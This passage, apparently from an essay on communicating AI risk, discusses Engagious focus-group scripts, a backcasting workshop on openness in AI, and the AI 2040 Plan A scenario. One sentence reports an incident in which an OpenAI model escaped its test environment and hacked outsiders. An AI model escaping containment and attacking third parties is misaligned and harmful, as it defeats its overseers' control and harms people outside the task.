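Campaigners can also combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script began with present problems and then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders. According to Engagious, participants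 no longer dismissed the later dangers as scaremongering.

After hearing about the incident, people also mentioned films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*. The new script may have prompted this by acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood. In this case, people apparently did not dismiss the warning for resembling a film, perhaps because they had just heard about a real event.

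Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. The sessions measured how people reacted to a message, and a participant horrified by the break-in may still not know why it happened. In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for rules like these. A pause in AI development was not among the six, and would probably be harder to sell without the extinction argument.

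### Detailed good futures

Some researchers think the public also needs good futures to consider, partly because of the imagination gap. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that used backcasting. Participants described the world they wanted in ten years, including its values and the role of AI, and asked what kinds of openness, governance and design could lead to it.

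The participants wanted social and economic justice, human connection, democratic control of AI, personal agency and a healthy environment. These goals are more ambitious than the household robots that the students in Budapest imagined, but they are mostly values, and many different societies could claim to meet them. People who attend a workshop on openness in AI may also agree with each other more than the public would. Backcasting becomes more useful when a group turns a value into something people can check, such as who can inspect an AI system and who can switch it off.

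*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a "positive vision", is far more specific. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. People are materially comfortable, but Kokotajlo expects great social upheaval. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

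Those numbers make Plan A an unusual kind of good news, but its detail may limit its audience. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* asked who such scenarios are for, saying that politicians do not know or care about some of the ideas in them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says that summaries don't do the plan justice because the point was to work it out step by step. A popular version would therefore have to leave out much of what makes the plan useful.

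A detailed description of a good future can give people something to investigate, even if they find that future unlikely. Plan A depends on America and China being able to check each other's AI projects. It says this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. An engineer can dispute that figure or help design the inspection equipment without first deciding how likely extinction is.
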